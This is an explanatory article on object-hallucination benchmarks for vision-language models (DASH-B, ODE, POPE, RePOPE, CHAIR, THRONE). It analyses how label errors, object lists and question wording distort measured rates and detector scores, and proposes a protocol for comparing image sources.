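4. It keeps photographs for which the tested model says "yes" and the detector's confidence that the object is present is at most 0.1.
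5. It looks for more photographs like those, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by appearance.

Generated images help find failures that a person might not predict. PaliGemma-3B, for example, hallucinated a leopard in pictures of beads and a bathtub in pictures of bath bombs. Augustin and colleagues tested PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models and found over 19,000 groups of images that cause such errors, containing 950,000 images in total.

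There were too many photographs to check them all by hand, so the researchers checked ten random images per object from PaliGemma's results. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few categories. For instance, the detector didn't count vans as cars, so a model that correctly reported a car could appear to hallucinate.

PaliGemma's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It answered "yes" for 88% of the pictures found with generated queries when asked "Can a [object] be seen in the image?", the wording used in the search, but for only 28% when asked "Is [object] in the image?", which its training had used for a similar task. The LLaVA-NeXT model built on the language model Vicuna answered "yes" for 87% with either wording. A model's familiarity with a question can therefore change its measured rate considerably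 on the same pictures, so a fair comparison of image sources needs the same wording throughout.

### The DASH-B benchmark

DASH-B is a smaller set drawn from these results. To avoid failures peculiar to the three models used in the search, Augustin and colleagues kept only pictures on which Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B also failed. They chose 70 objects, and two people confirmed that each picture lacked the relevant object. They then added an equal number of Flickr photographs that do show the objects, for a reported total of 2,682 images.

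The table gives results for some of the models on its leaderboard, alongside their accuracy on POPE:

| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | "Yes" to absent objects, DASH-B | "Yes" to present objects, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 86.3% | 23.0% | 95.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 77.5% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8% | 74.1% | 49.7% | 97.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 71.4% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
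| PaliGemma2-10B | 87.7% | 69.8% | 52.0% | 91.6% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 87.2% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 87.6% | 53.7% | 89.6% | 96.9% |

These models are no longer recent. *FINER* (2026) reports scores of 74.6 on DASH-B and 86.4 on POPE for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its training method, which teaches models to reject false details in questions, raised the DASH-B scores of two InternVL-3.5 models by about six points each.

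Every model in the table recognises more than 90% of the objects that are present, so the differences in accuracy come mostly from how they handle absent objects. DASH-B also separates models with almost equal POPE scores. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest POPE accuracy of the 18 models on the leaderboard but the highest DASH-B accuracy. Across all 18, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.4, or 0.6 without GPT-4o-mini.

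The measured rates can't show how common hallucination is on web photographs. For example, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B would both have a rate of 100% on DASH-B's absent objects, but only because the researchers removed every picture that either model had answered correctly. The rates of the three models used in the search are also biased upwards.

For other models, a rate of 50% means that they share about half of these failures, so different models make many of the same mistakes. But subtracting a model's POPE rate from its DASH-B rate would mostly measure how well the search worked. Estimating how common hallucination is would require a random sample of photographs and objects, chosen without looking at any model's answers.

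The pictures are also not necessarily new to the models, since developers use LAION's collections to train image encoders and vision-language models. Training on these pictures could cause some of the errors. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a kind of bird, in thousands of mountain scenes and other pictures without one. The researchers suspect that it learned the association from places such as Ptarmigan Peak. If its training data included a photograph of that mountain with the name in the caption, the overlap would have made the model more likely to hallucinate the bird, contrary to premise 2. A simple test would be to check how often the captions of DASH's pictures contain the absent object's name.

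### Generated pictures with two listed objects

*ODE* avoids old photographs by generating 808 images. It takes objects from AMBER's list, combines two in a prompt such as "a black running dog and a yellow frisbee", and uses a detector to discard images that are missing either object. Pairs in the "Standard" set often appear together in existing data, those in the "Long-tail" set appear together less often, and those in the "Fictional" set never do. The "Random" set pairs objects regardless of how often they appear together.

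LLaVA-1.5's results differ widely between the two tests:

| Pictures | Measured rate per mention | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 7.7% | 29.0% |
| Standard | 38.9% | 44.6% |
| Long-tail | 44.5% | 67.1% |
| Random | 45.2% | 30.4% |
| Fictional | 48.0% | 33.3% |

Differences in labeling could account for most of the rise from 7.7% to 38.9%, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that testing on photographs understates how much the model hallucinates. AMBER's annotators recorded everything visible in each picture. *ODE* claims that its list covers every object in its images, but its labels come from the objects requested in the prompt, which the detector then checks for. An image generator can add a lawn, a tree or a fence that nobody requested, and a model that correctly mentions one could be marked as hallucinating.

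Suppose each picture has only two listed objects. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions cover 77.7% of the listed objects in the Standard set, or about 1.55 per picture. If each description also mentions one unlisted object, the measured rate is:

1 ÷ (1.55 + 1) = 39%

That almost exactly matches the published figure. A description of the dog, the frisbee and the grass beneath them would be enough, even if the grass is there. On AMBER, the model could mention the same grass and get credit.

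Another score supports this explanation. Both benchmarks list absent objects that a model is likely to hallucinate, and report what share of all mentions are on that list. For LLaVA-1.5, the share rises from 3.7% on AMBER to 8.6% on the Standard set, but this is about half of the measured hallucination rate on AMBER and less than a quarter on the Standard set. Much of the remainder could be real background objects, although *ODE*'s list, which a program builds from how often objects appear together, may miss more of the model's hallucinations.

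Newer models also do little better than LLaVA-1.5 on the Standard set, with 38.5% for InternVL-2.5 and 44.2% for Qwen2-VL. This would be expected if many of the objects counted as hallucinations were actually in the photographs, because a better model would still mention them.

Some of the rise may be real. When Zheng and colleagues cropped photographs to about a third of their area and relabelled them, hallucinations appeared earlier in the descriptions. They suggest that models start inventing details when they run out of things to describe. A picture built around two objects could have the same effect. If people labelled every object in the Standard pictures, we could see how much of the 38.9% remains.

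The yes/no results are misleading in a different way. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about whether an object is present barely changes, from 71.0% on AMBER to 69.5% on the Standard set. On AMBER, however, all of these questions are about absent objects. The published scores imply that only about two-thirds are on the Standard set, and that the model gets nearly all the others right:

⅔ × 55.4% + ⅓ × 97.5% ≈ 69.5%

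On questions about absent objects alone, the share of wrong "yes" answers rises from 29.0% to 44.6%. Including the easy questions about present objects obscures this increase.

Even that rise is hard to attribute to the pictures. AMBER's annotators confirmed that its absent objects were missing, while *ODE*'s program chose objects that often appear with those in the picture, so some may be visible. The four generated sets also differ more from one another than the Standard set does from AMBER. In the Random set, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 30.4% of absent objects, almost the same as on AMBER, yet its measured hallucination rate per object mentioned was nearly six times as high. Incomplete labels would explain both results, because an unlabeled background object counts as a hallucination whenever the model mentions it in a description, but affects a yes/no test only when a question asks about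 it.

LLaVA-1.5 is the safest model to compare because Wang and colleagues and *ODE* report almost the same rates for it on AMBER's absent objects, 28.5% and 29.0%. Their rates differ widely for CogVLM (26.7% and 79.1%) and MiniGPT-4 (33.3% and 3.1%). These gaps are larger than LLaVA-1.5's whole rise from AMBER to the Standard set, and might come from different versions of the models or different ways of reading their answers.

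## Missing labels, longer object lists and other causes of a higher measured rate

Contrary to premise 4, every alternative to COCO so far has changed something besides overlap: the labels, the object list, the pictures or the way absent objects are chosen. Any of these changes can raise the measured rate even if the model hallucinates no more than before.

### Missing labels in descriptions

Let h be the true rate per mention, so that a share 1 − h of all mentions is correct. If a share m of these correct mentions name an object without a label, the benchmark counts them as hallucinations too:

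measured rate = h + (1 − h) × m

Chen and colleagues measured an average of 21.4% on COCO and 38.8% on Objects365. Suppose COCO's labels are complete and the true rate is 21.4% on both sources. The Objects365 average then requires an m of about 22%:

0.214 + 0.786 × 0.221 = 0.388

Missing labels could therefore produce the whole average rise if annotators had left out just over a fifth of the objects that the models correctly mentioned. This is only a bound, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure m. The value needed ranges from 11% for InstructBLIP to 31% for Gemma-4. Such a spread is possible, since m depends on what a model mentions as well as on the labels. A model that also mentions the lamp and the extension lead will name something the annotators skipped more often than a model that names only the dog in the middle of the picture.

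For the same reason, m isn't simply the share of objects that lack a label. Let c be the completeness of the labels, meaning the share of categories visible in the pictures that have a label. Let k be how often a model mentions an unlabelled category relative to a labelled one. Then:

m = (1 − c) × k ÷ [c + (1 − c) × k]

If k is 1, m equals 1 − c. In practice k is probably lower, because annotators and models both tend to overlook small or half-hidden things. The table shows the measured rate of a model with a true rate of 21.4% under published estimates of completeness:

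| Labels | Completeness | Measured rate if k = 1 | Measured rate if k = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, higher estimate | 99% | 22% | 22% |
| COCO, lower estimate | 83% | 35% | 29% |
| OpenImages, without difficult objects | 59% | 54% | 42% |
| OpenImages, all objects | 43% | 66% | 53% |

For missing labels to explain the whole rise, Objects365's labels would have to be about 78% complete if k is 1, and about 64% complete if k is ½. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kaul and colleagues report how complete the labels are.

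The OpenImages rows apply only to a test that treats every unlabelled category as absent. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), which presents images meant to make object detectors fail, warns that missing labels in OpenImages make precision on it hard to compare with precision on COCO. The two percentages come from Kuznetsova and colleagues' check of the 2018 release. According to Google Research's *Announcing Open Images V5 and the ICCV 2019 Open Images Challenge*, the next release added more than 400,000 boxes to the validation and test sets, so tests that use the later labels may have fewer missing labels.

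COCO also has gaps. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that re-annotation increased the number of labelled objects in COCO by 40%, mainly because the original annotators had missed so many. This figure counts individual objects, so it is not directly comparable to a completeness of 83% or 99%. If annotators drew boxes around only eight of the twelve people in a crowd, a detection benchmark would be missing a third of them, but CHAIR and POPE would be unaffected because the image would still have the label "person".

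A small manual check could show how much missing labels matter on Objects365, by comparing 100 of the mentions that CHAIR marked as hallucinated with their images. If missing labels caused the entire rise, about 45% of these mentions would name objects that are really there, since (38.8 − 21.4) ÷ 38.8 = 0.45. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish 45% from 10%.

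Kaul and colleagues did a similar check on COCO. In 90 descriptions by six models, they found 71 false mentions, of which 69 were outright hallucinations and two were confusions with a similar-looking object. They listed none as a real object without a label. This suggests that missing labels add little to THRONE's rates on COCO, though the researchers may not have been looking for them.

### Missing labels in yes/no tests

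For a yes/no test, let f be the true rate, the share of truly absent objects to which the model says "yes". Let u be the share of supposedly absent objects that are in fact in the picture, and d the share of those to which the model says "yes". Then:

measured rate = (1 − u) × f + u × d = f + u × (d − f)

The rise can't exceed u, which is usually small when a program picks the absent objects at random. Suppose a picture shows eight of the 365 categories and the annotators missed two. A question about a randomly chosen unlabelled category then has a 2 in 359 chance, or about 0.6%, of naming one of those two. The same missing labels have a much larger effect in the free-description test, where a model that correctly mentions all eight categories has a quarter of those mentions counted as hallucinations.

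The formula also shows how many labels would have to be missing to explain a published rise. In Liu and colleagues' extension of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 21% of absent objects on COCO and 39% on nocaps, where it also said "yes" to 93% of present objects. If only missing labels had changed, u on nocaps would have to be about 25% (0.18 ÷ (0.93 − 0.21)), meaning that one in four supposedly absent objects would be visible in the picture.

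### RePOPE's corrections to COCO's labels

*RePOPE* shows how large u is on COCO itself. Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein, two of the three DASH researchers, had POPE's 500 images labelled again. Two people agreed on whether each object in POPE's questions was visible, not visible or ambiguous:

| Questions, by POPE's label | Object visible | Object not visible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
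| Absent, random variant | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular variant | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial variant | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

Most of the objects wrongly labelled as present were similar or related to something in the picture. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and parsley as broccoli. The objects they missed were hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous questions and corrected the wrong labels.

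Missing labels can raise POPE's measured rates on COCO only slightly, since u is at most a few percent in every variant. The value of u is higher in the popular and adversarial variants because an object that is common, or that often appears with the other objects in the image, is more likely to be somewhere in the background.

The random variant also gives a rough estimate of how complete COCO's labels are. Five of its 1,500 supposedly absent objects were visible. Each image has at most 77 unlabelled categories, so this implies about one missing category for every four images. If each image has four correctly labelled categories, COCO's labels are about 94% complete, which is between the two published estimates. This estimate is based on only five cases, so it could easily be off by several points.

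The corrections changed the models' F1 scores far more than their hallucination rates. The table gives five of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, ranked by average F1 over the three variants. The rates are the share of "yes" answers about absent objects, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | F1 rank, POPE | F1 rank, RePOPE | Rate, random: POPE → RePOPE | Rate, adversarial: POPE → RePOPE |
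|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 4.0% → 6.9% | 24.1% → 21.2% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 1.6% → 3.0% | 9.7% → 8.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama | 7 | 16 | 5.9% → 9.0% | 21.9% → 20.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 0.8% → 2.0% | 7.5% → 5.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 0.7% → 1.8% | 4.3% → 3.8% |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the old and new F1 scores is almost exactly zero. The F1 scores on POPE ranged only from 85.7% to 90.1%, so modest changes were enough to reorder the models. Ranking the models by their number of wrong "yes" answers instead gives a correlation of 0.99.

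Nearly a quarter of POPE's 1,500 questions about objects labeled as present had a wrong or doubtful label. InternVL2.5-78B answered "no" to 254 of the 1,500, but only about 78 of those answers counted as mistakes after the corrections. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" more often, and agreeing with wrong labels had raised its original score.

On the random variant, the corrections raised the measured rate. They changed the labels of about 139 questions from present to absent. Many of these questions were about lookalikes, and they were hard for models. InternVL2.5-26B must have answered "yes" to at least 51 of them, or 37%, compared with 4% of the questions about absent objects in POPE's original random variant. COCO's false labels had caused such hallucinations to be counted as correct answers. An image source with fewer false labels will have a higher measured rate for that reason alone.

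### Longer object lists

When a list grows from 80 categories to 365, a free-description test can score words that it previously ignored. If s is the share of mentions that belong to categories on both lists, then:

measured rate = s × rate on shared categories + (1 − s) × rate on added categories

Suppose half of the mentions on Objects365 named added categories and 56% of those counted as hallucinated. The overall rate would be about 38.8% even if the rate on shared categories stayed at 21.4%. A longer list could thus produce the whole average rise that Chen and colleagues report even if no labels were missing, and their published averages fit both explanations. A longer list doesn't always raise the rate, however. On AMBER it seems to have lowered Qwen3-VL's rate, because annotators had labelled the extra objects the model mentioned.

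Models might score worse on added categories for several reasons. Many of these categories are rarer, so models have had fewer examples to learn from. Some are finer, so a correct answer, such as calling a sandal a shoe, may be counted as an error. But rarity alone doesn't seem to explain THRONE's results. Its measured rate rose by about the same amount whether or not it was averaged over categories, even though that averaging gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

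Word matching also causes errors, such as mistaking the colour orange for the fruit. CHAIR also counts a cat as hallucinated if a caption mentions the word "cat" printed on a shirt, and a simple text search can find "table" in "tablecloth". A longer object list makes such errors more likely.

This problem remains when language models score the descriptions. THRONE's three models answer questions about every category on the list. If they wrongly found one in every thousand categories they checked, they would add 0.08 false mentions per description with COCO's list and 0.37 with Objects365's. Their actual error rate on Objects365 is unknown.

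Scoring only the categories that both lists define in the same way would control for differences between the lists, and it wouldn't require any new descriptions. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could rerun it and report the rate on those categories separately.

### How the share of absent categories changes precision

In a yes/no test, a longer list can lower precision by arithmetic alone. Let p be the share of questions about present objects, r the model's recall and f its rate of wrong "yes" answers. Then:

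precision = p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

POPE keeps p at one half. It asks about at most 12 categories per image, counting all three variants. Kaul and colleagues extended it to every one of the 80 categories on all 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set and called the result POPE-C. In the table, the last column follows from their precision and recall if three categories are present in the average image:

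| Model and test | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3, POPE | 58.0% | 98.4% | 73.0% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.3, POPE-C | 7.7% | 99.2% | 14.3% | about 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | 81.9% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE-C | 58.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | about 2% |

Precision fell sharply for all 11 models on POPE-C, and Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. That is true of the number of wrong answers per image, since LLaVA-1.5 gave about 1.8 wrong "yes" answers per image, against 2.6 correct ones. But it said "yes" to about 2% of the questions about absent objects, down from 20% on POPE, because most of the added questions were easy, like whether there is a giraffe in the kitchen. Precision still fell because POPE-C has about 26 questions about absent objects for each one about a present object.

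The same thing would happen in an exhaustive test on Objects365. A model that answers "yes" for 86% of present objects and 2% of absent ones has a precision of 63% when three of 80 categories are present, but 42% when six of 365 are. Comparisons between sources should therefore use the percentage of absent objects for which the model answers "yes", or keep p equal.

Kaul and colleagues also tried the reverse, scoring THRONE's descriptions only on the categories that POPE's sampling would select. Class-wise precision for the same descriptions rose by about 15 points on average. LLaVA-1.5's precision rose from 69.9% to 86.2%, a gain as large as its drop between COCO and Objects365.

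### Differences in the pictures and the questions

Crowded scenes give a model more to mention. If a description mentions n objects and each has the same chance q of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 10%, that is 27% for three mentions and 47% for six. Per-caption rates will therefore be higher on a crowded source even if the model is equally reliable there. The per-mention rate corrects for the number of mentions but not for small objects, which are harder for models to identify and for annotators to notice. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* considers only objects at least 40 pixels tall in its stricter check for label errors. A hallucination test can't filter mentions this way because a hallucinated object has no height, so it has to match whole pictures by the number and size of their labelled objects.

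Models hallucinate more towards the end of a long description, so an image source that leads to longer descriptions will tend to have a higher rate. Conversely, Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by naming one object correctly and answering "A natural scene" for every other picture. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 alongside CHAIR for this reason. Scoring the same number of objects in each description, counting from the beginning, controls for length more directly.

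In a yes/no test, the choice of absent objects can matter more than the image source, as the gap between InternVL2.5-26B's random and adversarial rates shows. "Popular" and "adversarial" also mean different things on different sources, because POPE ranks categories by how often they appear in each dataset. To control for this, researchers can ask about the same categories equally often on both sources and have people confirm that each object is absent. They should also keep the number of objects per question the same. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) notes that models hallucinate more when they have to attend to several objects at once.

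Photographic style is the hardest difference to control because there is no obvious unit for measuring it. COCO's creators avoided pictures with one large object in the centre, while another collection may be full of them, or may contain newer and sharper photographs. Matching the number and size of objects removes some of this difference. To account for the rest, researchers need to test a comparison model that was trained on neither source. If its hallucination rate is also higher on the new pictures, they are probably harder.

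### A protocol for comparing two image sources

The controls fit together in one procedure, here for descriptions of COCO and Objects365 pictures:

1. List the categories that both sources define in the same way, settle doubtful cases such as whether "tv" includes monitors, and ignore the rest.
2. Draw 2,000 pairs of pictures, one from each source, with the same number of shared categories and objects of similar size. Leave out pictures that someone selected because a model failed on them.
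3. Give the model the same prompt for every picture and score the first three different objects in each description. Replace a pair if either description names fewer than three.
4. Use the same scoring program throughout, without COCO's human captions, since Objects365 has none.
5. From each source, take 300 mentions that the program marked as hallucinated and 300 that it marked as correct. Have people check them against the pictures without knowing what the program decided.
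6. Repeat everything with a model that has trained on neither source.

The checks in step 5 give two shares. Let a be the share of supposedly hallucinated objects that are in the picture, and b the share of supposedly correct ones that aren't. Then:

corrected rate = measured rate × (1 − a) + (1 − measured rate) × b

An invented example shows how a large rise might shrink. The checkers find that a is 5% on COCO and 30% on Objects365, and that b is 1% on both:

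| Stage | COCO | Objects365 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Shared categories only | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Matched pictures | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| First three objects only | 18% | 28% | 10 |
| Corrected labels | 17.9% | 20.3% | 2.4 |

In this example, re-labelling appears to account for 7.6 of the 20 points and the object list for six. Those shares would change if the researchers applied the controls in a different order, because the effects interact. For instance, added categories may have more missing labels than shared ones, and the researchers would attribute that overlap to whichever control they applied first. The final difference doesn't depend on the order.

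Its margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, mostly because people checked only a few hundred mentions from each source. Checking more would be worthwhile because the remaining difference still has to be separated into the effect of overlap and the effect of harder pictures. If the comparison model from step 6 had a corrected rate 1.5 points higher on Objects365 than on COCO, about one point of the difference would be attributed to overlap.

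## Whether explanations found on COCO hold on other images

Researchers also use these benchmarks to study what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. The model describes thousands of pictures, and the researchers sort the objects it mentions into real and hallucinated ones, then look for internal differences between the two groups. Most of this work uses COCO pictures, so the differences could occur in models generally or result from COCO's pictures and labels.

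Two studies have compared such differences on COCO and Objects365. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) covered MiniGPT-4, Shikra and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues later covered the six models whose hallucination rates they measured.

### The signals

A model writes a description one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each of its layers produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every word and every patch of the image. A detector uses these by-products to give each mentioned object a suspicion score, without a second model. Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors and one much simpler rule:

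- Output uncertainty: Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gave the word a low probability. Entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many words.
- Attention: Attention weights determine how much each image patch and earlier word contributes to the next word. SVAR adds up the weights on the image and treats a low total as suspicious. PAS adds up the weights on the description so far and treats a high total as suspicious.
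- Similarity between word and image: Contextual Lens compares the word's vector with those of all the patches and takes the best match. Internal Confidence takes the highest probability that any single patch would give the word. GLSim combines two similarities.
- Position: The later a word comes in the description, the more suspicious it is.

Park and Li's GLSim has a local and a global part. The local part finds the image patches that most strongly predict the word and measures how similar their vectors are to the word's. The global part compares the word's vector with that of the prompt's last token, which summarises the whole image.

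GLSim score = w × global similarity + (1 − w) × local similarity

In a birthday picture without a table, the global part accepted "dining table" because tables fit such scenes, but the local part found no good match. In a picture of a motorcycle, the local part wrongly matched the leather seat to "handbag" because the two look similar, but the global part detected that a handbag didn't fit the scene.

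### Detection on COCO and Objects365

The table shows each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random hallucinated object as more likely to be hallucinated than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. The first two columns of results are averages over Park and Li's four models, and the last two are averages over Chen and colleagues' six.

| Detector | COCO, four models | Objects365, four models | COCO, six models | Objects365, six models |
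|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 61.7 | 59.5 | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| Entropy | 62.7 | 60.1 | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Internal Confidence | 72.2 | 66.8 | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| Contextual Lens | 77.1 | 63.8 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| GLSim | 84.6 | 71.9 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| SVAR | 76.1 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| PAS | – | – | 81.2 | 68.6 |
| Position | – | – | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Every detector does worse on Objects365. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the detectors' relative performance is similar on both sources, and the rank correlation between their seven averages is about 0.8, but the best detector changes from SVAR to GLSim. Contextual Lens transfers worst, losing about half of its advantage over guessing in both studies. Its score for Gemma-4 falls from 53.9% to 40.3%, so on Objects365 it tends to rate real objects as more likely to be hallucinated than objects that actually are.

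The change in which method ranks first is too small to mean much. SVAR leads GLSim by 1.8 points on COCO and trails it by 1.3 on Objects365, but the two studies' results differ by more than that on COCO alone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report almost the same AUROC for GLSim (83.7% and 83.5%) but different ones for SVAR (74.7% and 81.1%). Chen and colleagues matched words to tokens more strictly, which may explain part of the difference.

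Detection isn't always harder outside COCO. The detector that Wen and colleagues tested did better on Pascal VOC than on POPE.

### Why one score rises while detection gets worse

Chen and colleagues also report AUPRC, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. GLSim's AUPRC rises from 49.3% on COCO to 60.7% on Objects365, although its AUROC falls.

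The reason is that hallucinations are more common on Objects365, at 38.8% of mentions compared with 21.4% on COCO. A detector that flags objects at random will therefore be right more often there. Take an invented detector and 1,000 mentions from each source:

| | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects | 214 | 388 |
| Share of them flagged | 70% | 65% |
| Real objects | 786 | 612 |
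| Share of them flagged | 20% | 28% |
| Precision | 49% | 60% |

On Objects365, this detector misses more hallucinations and raises more false alarms, yet its precision is higher.

Park and Li's scores move in the opposite direction from Chen and colleagues' because Park and Li measure how well a detector picks out real objects, which are less common on Objects365. For GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li's precision-recall score falls from 94.2% to 74.6%, while Chen and colleagues' rises from 60.7% to 66.2%. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

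### Attention and word position

SVAR might work on COCO only because hallucinations tend to come late in a description. A model attends less to the image as its description gets longer, and a word's position in the description predicts hallucination almost as well as SVAR does. SVAR's success therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image.

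Chen and colleagues tested how much an object's position in the text affects its suspicion score. They either deleted all the sentences before the object or replaced them with filler of similar length, such as remarks on lighting that would suit any picture. Both changes remove most of the earlier content, but only deletion moves the object closer to the start. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute 93% of the resulting drop in SVAR's scores to position. The share was 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens.

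They then replaced the picture with a blank grey one and kept the original description. SVAR and PAS detected this model's hallucinations almost as well as before. Since the detectors work without the picture, their success is poor evidence that neglecting the picture causes hallucination.

These findings about the detectors seem to hold outside COCO, since Chen and colleagues report similar dependence on position and sensitivity to the image on Objects365. But hallucinations from Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 are less consistently late in the output there, so position predicts them less well. Its AUROC falls from 73.9% to 56.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 77.0% to 62.3% for InternVL2. It is also low for Gemma-4, at 56.2%, but stays above 72% for the three older models.

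This makes Objects365 useful for separating attention from position. For Qwen3-VL, SVAR beats position by about five points on COCO and by almost 15 on Objects365, where SVAR still reaches 71.5%. Qwen3-VL's attention weights must therefore contain information about hallucination that position doesn't. The blank-image test supports this, because SVAR got worse for Qwen3-VL without the picture. An explanation based on attention may be right for Qwen3-VL even though LLaVA-1.5's results give little support for it.

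Changing the prompt can also show that a detector relies on how far into a description an object appears. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious objects in COCO pictures first, it hallucinated much earlier in its descriptions, and SVAR and PAS detected hallucinations little better than chance.

### Settings chosen separately for each source

Four of the detectors have settings that a researcher must choose, such as which layers to use. Chen and colleagues list separate settings for COCO and Objects365, and these differ in 14 of the 24 combinations of detector and model. Their Objects365 scores therefore show how well a detector can do with settings chosen for that dataset, and it might do worse with its COCO settings.

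The settings that work best are also part of the explanation, and they change between COCO and Objects365. For Gemma-4, the weight on GLSim's global part drops from 0.7 on COCO to 0.1 on Objects365, so the best sign of a hallucination changes from the object not fitting the scene to no part of the image matching the word. For Qwen3-VL, the best layer for PAS moves from 14 to 34. Some of these changes may be noise, since quite different settings can score almost the same.

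Different settings can't explain the whole drop in AUROC, however. Chen and colleagues used the same GLSim settings on both sources for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its AUROC still fell by eight points.

### Missing labels can make a detector look worse

Park and Li's counts suggest another reason for the drop. In descriptions of 5,000 pictures from each source, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned these numbers of objects:

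| | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as real | 14,910 | 14,357 |
| Counted as hallucinated | 4,121 | 9,850 |

On Objects365, the number of correct mentions fell slightly and the number of supposed hallucinations more than doubled. The other three models show the same pattern. Correct mentions should have risen, because Objects365 has a longer object list and more labelled objects per picture than COCO. Some of the additional supposed hallucinations may be real objects with missing or mismatched labels.

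Such errors would lower AUROC even if the detector worked as well as before. Suppose a share a of the supposed hallucinations are real objects, and the detector scores them like any other real object. Then:

measured AUROC = (1 − a) × true AUROC + a × 50%

If the true AUROC were the same as on COCO, 36% of the supposed hallucinations would have to be real objects with missing labels to explain SVAR's drop, 27% to explain GLSim's and 46% to explain position's. About 45% would have to be real objects to explain the entire rise in Chen and colleagues' average hallucination rate. Missing labels could therefore account for much of both the drops in AUROC and the rise in hallucination rate.

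They probably don't account for everything in this simple way, because all the detectors use the same labels and should need the same a. Unlabelled objects may be smaller than other real objects and come later in the description, which would affect some detectors more than others. Manually checking the supposed hallucinations would help here too, since researchers could recalculate AUROC using only the checked objects.

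### Whether the output layer causes hallucinations

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* attributes hallucinations to the model's output layer, which turns the last internal vector into word probabilities. It concludes that the model's internal vectors usually contain the information that an object is missing, but the output layer fails to use it.

The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. The researchers gave the model ordinary pictures with and without a certain kind of object, asked whether the object was there, and trained probes to predict the right answer from the vectors. They then tested the probes on POPEv2's altered pictures, in which a black patch covers an object. Probes on the image vectors were right almost 100% of the time in the early layers and 94.92% of the time in the deepest, while the model's own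 answers were right only 80.79% of the time.

The output layer also gave higher scores to objects that often appear with those in the picture. For an image with a remote control, a bed and a person, it scored a TV and a laptop, both absent, higher than absent objects that rarely appear with a remote.

The 14-point gap shows that the model's answers don't use all the available information, but it doesn't show that the output layer is the cause. Each probe averages the vectors from many positions, whereas the output layer receives only the last token's vector. If the information about the missing object never reaches that token, the problem is in the earlier layers. Training a probe on the last token's vector would be a fairer test.

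A probe also learns where to draw the line between "yes" and "no", while LLaVA-1.5 leans towards "yes", which could explain part of the gap. When the researchers fine-tuned only the output layer, the model correctly answered "no" for far more covered objects, but it also wrongly answered "no" for more visible ones. Changing the output layer can therefore reduce the errors, but they may start elsewhere in the model.

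The researchers call the problem a training bias, but POPEv2's pictures all come from COCO's 2017 training set. Repeating the experiment on unseen pictures would test whether the gap has anything to do with having trained on them. The same probes could be tested on pictures from COCO's validation set and on photographs newer than the model, with the same categories and similar patches:

- If the gap stayed at about 14 points, the model would have a general difficulty in turning what its vectors contain into an answer, whether or not it had trained on the picture.
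- If the gap shrank because the model's answers improved, training on a picture would be part of the cause.
- If the probes became less accurate, the vectors themselves would be less reliable on new pictures, and the output layer could explain less of the hallucination there.

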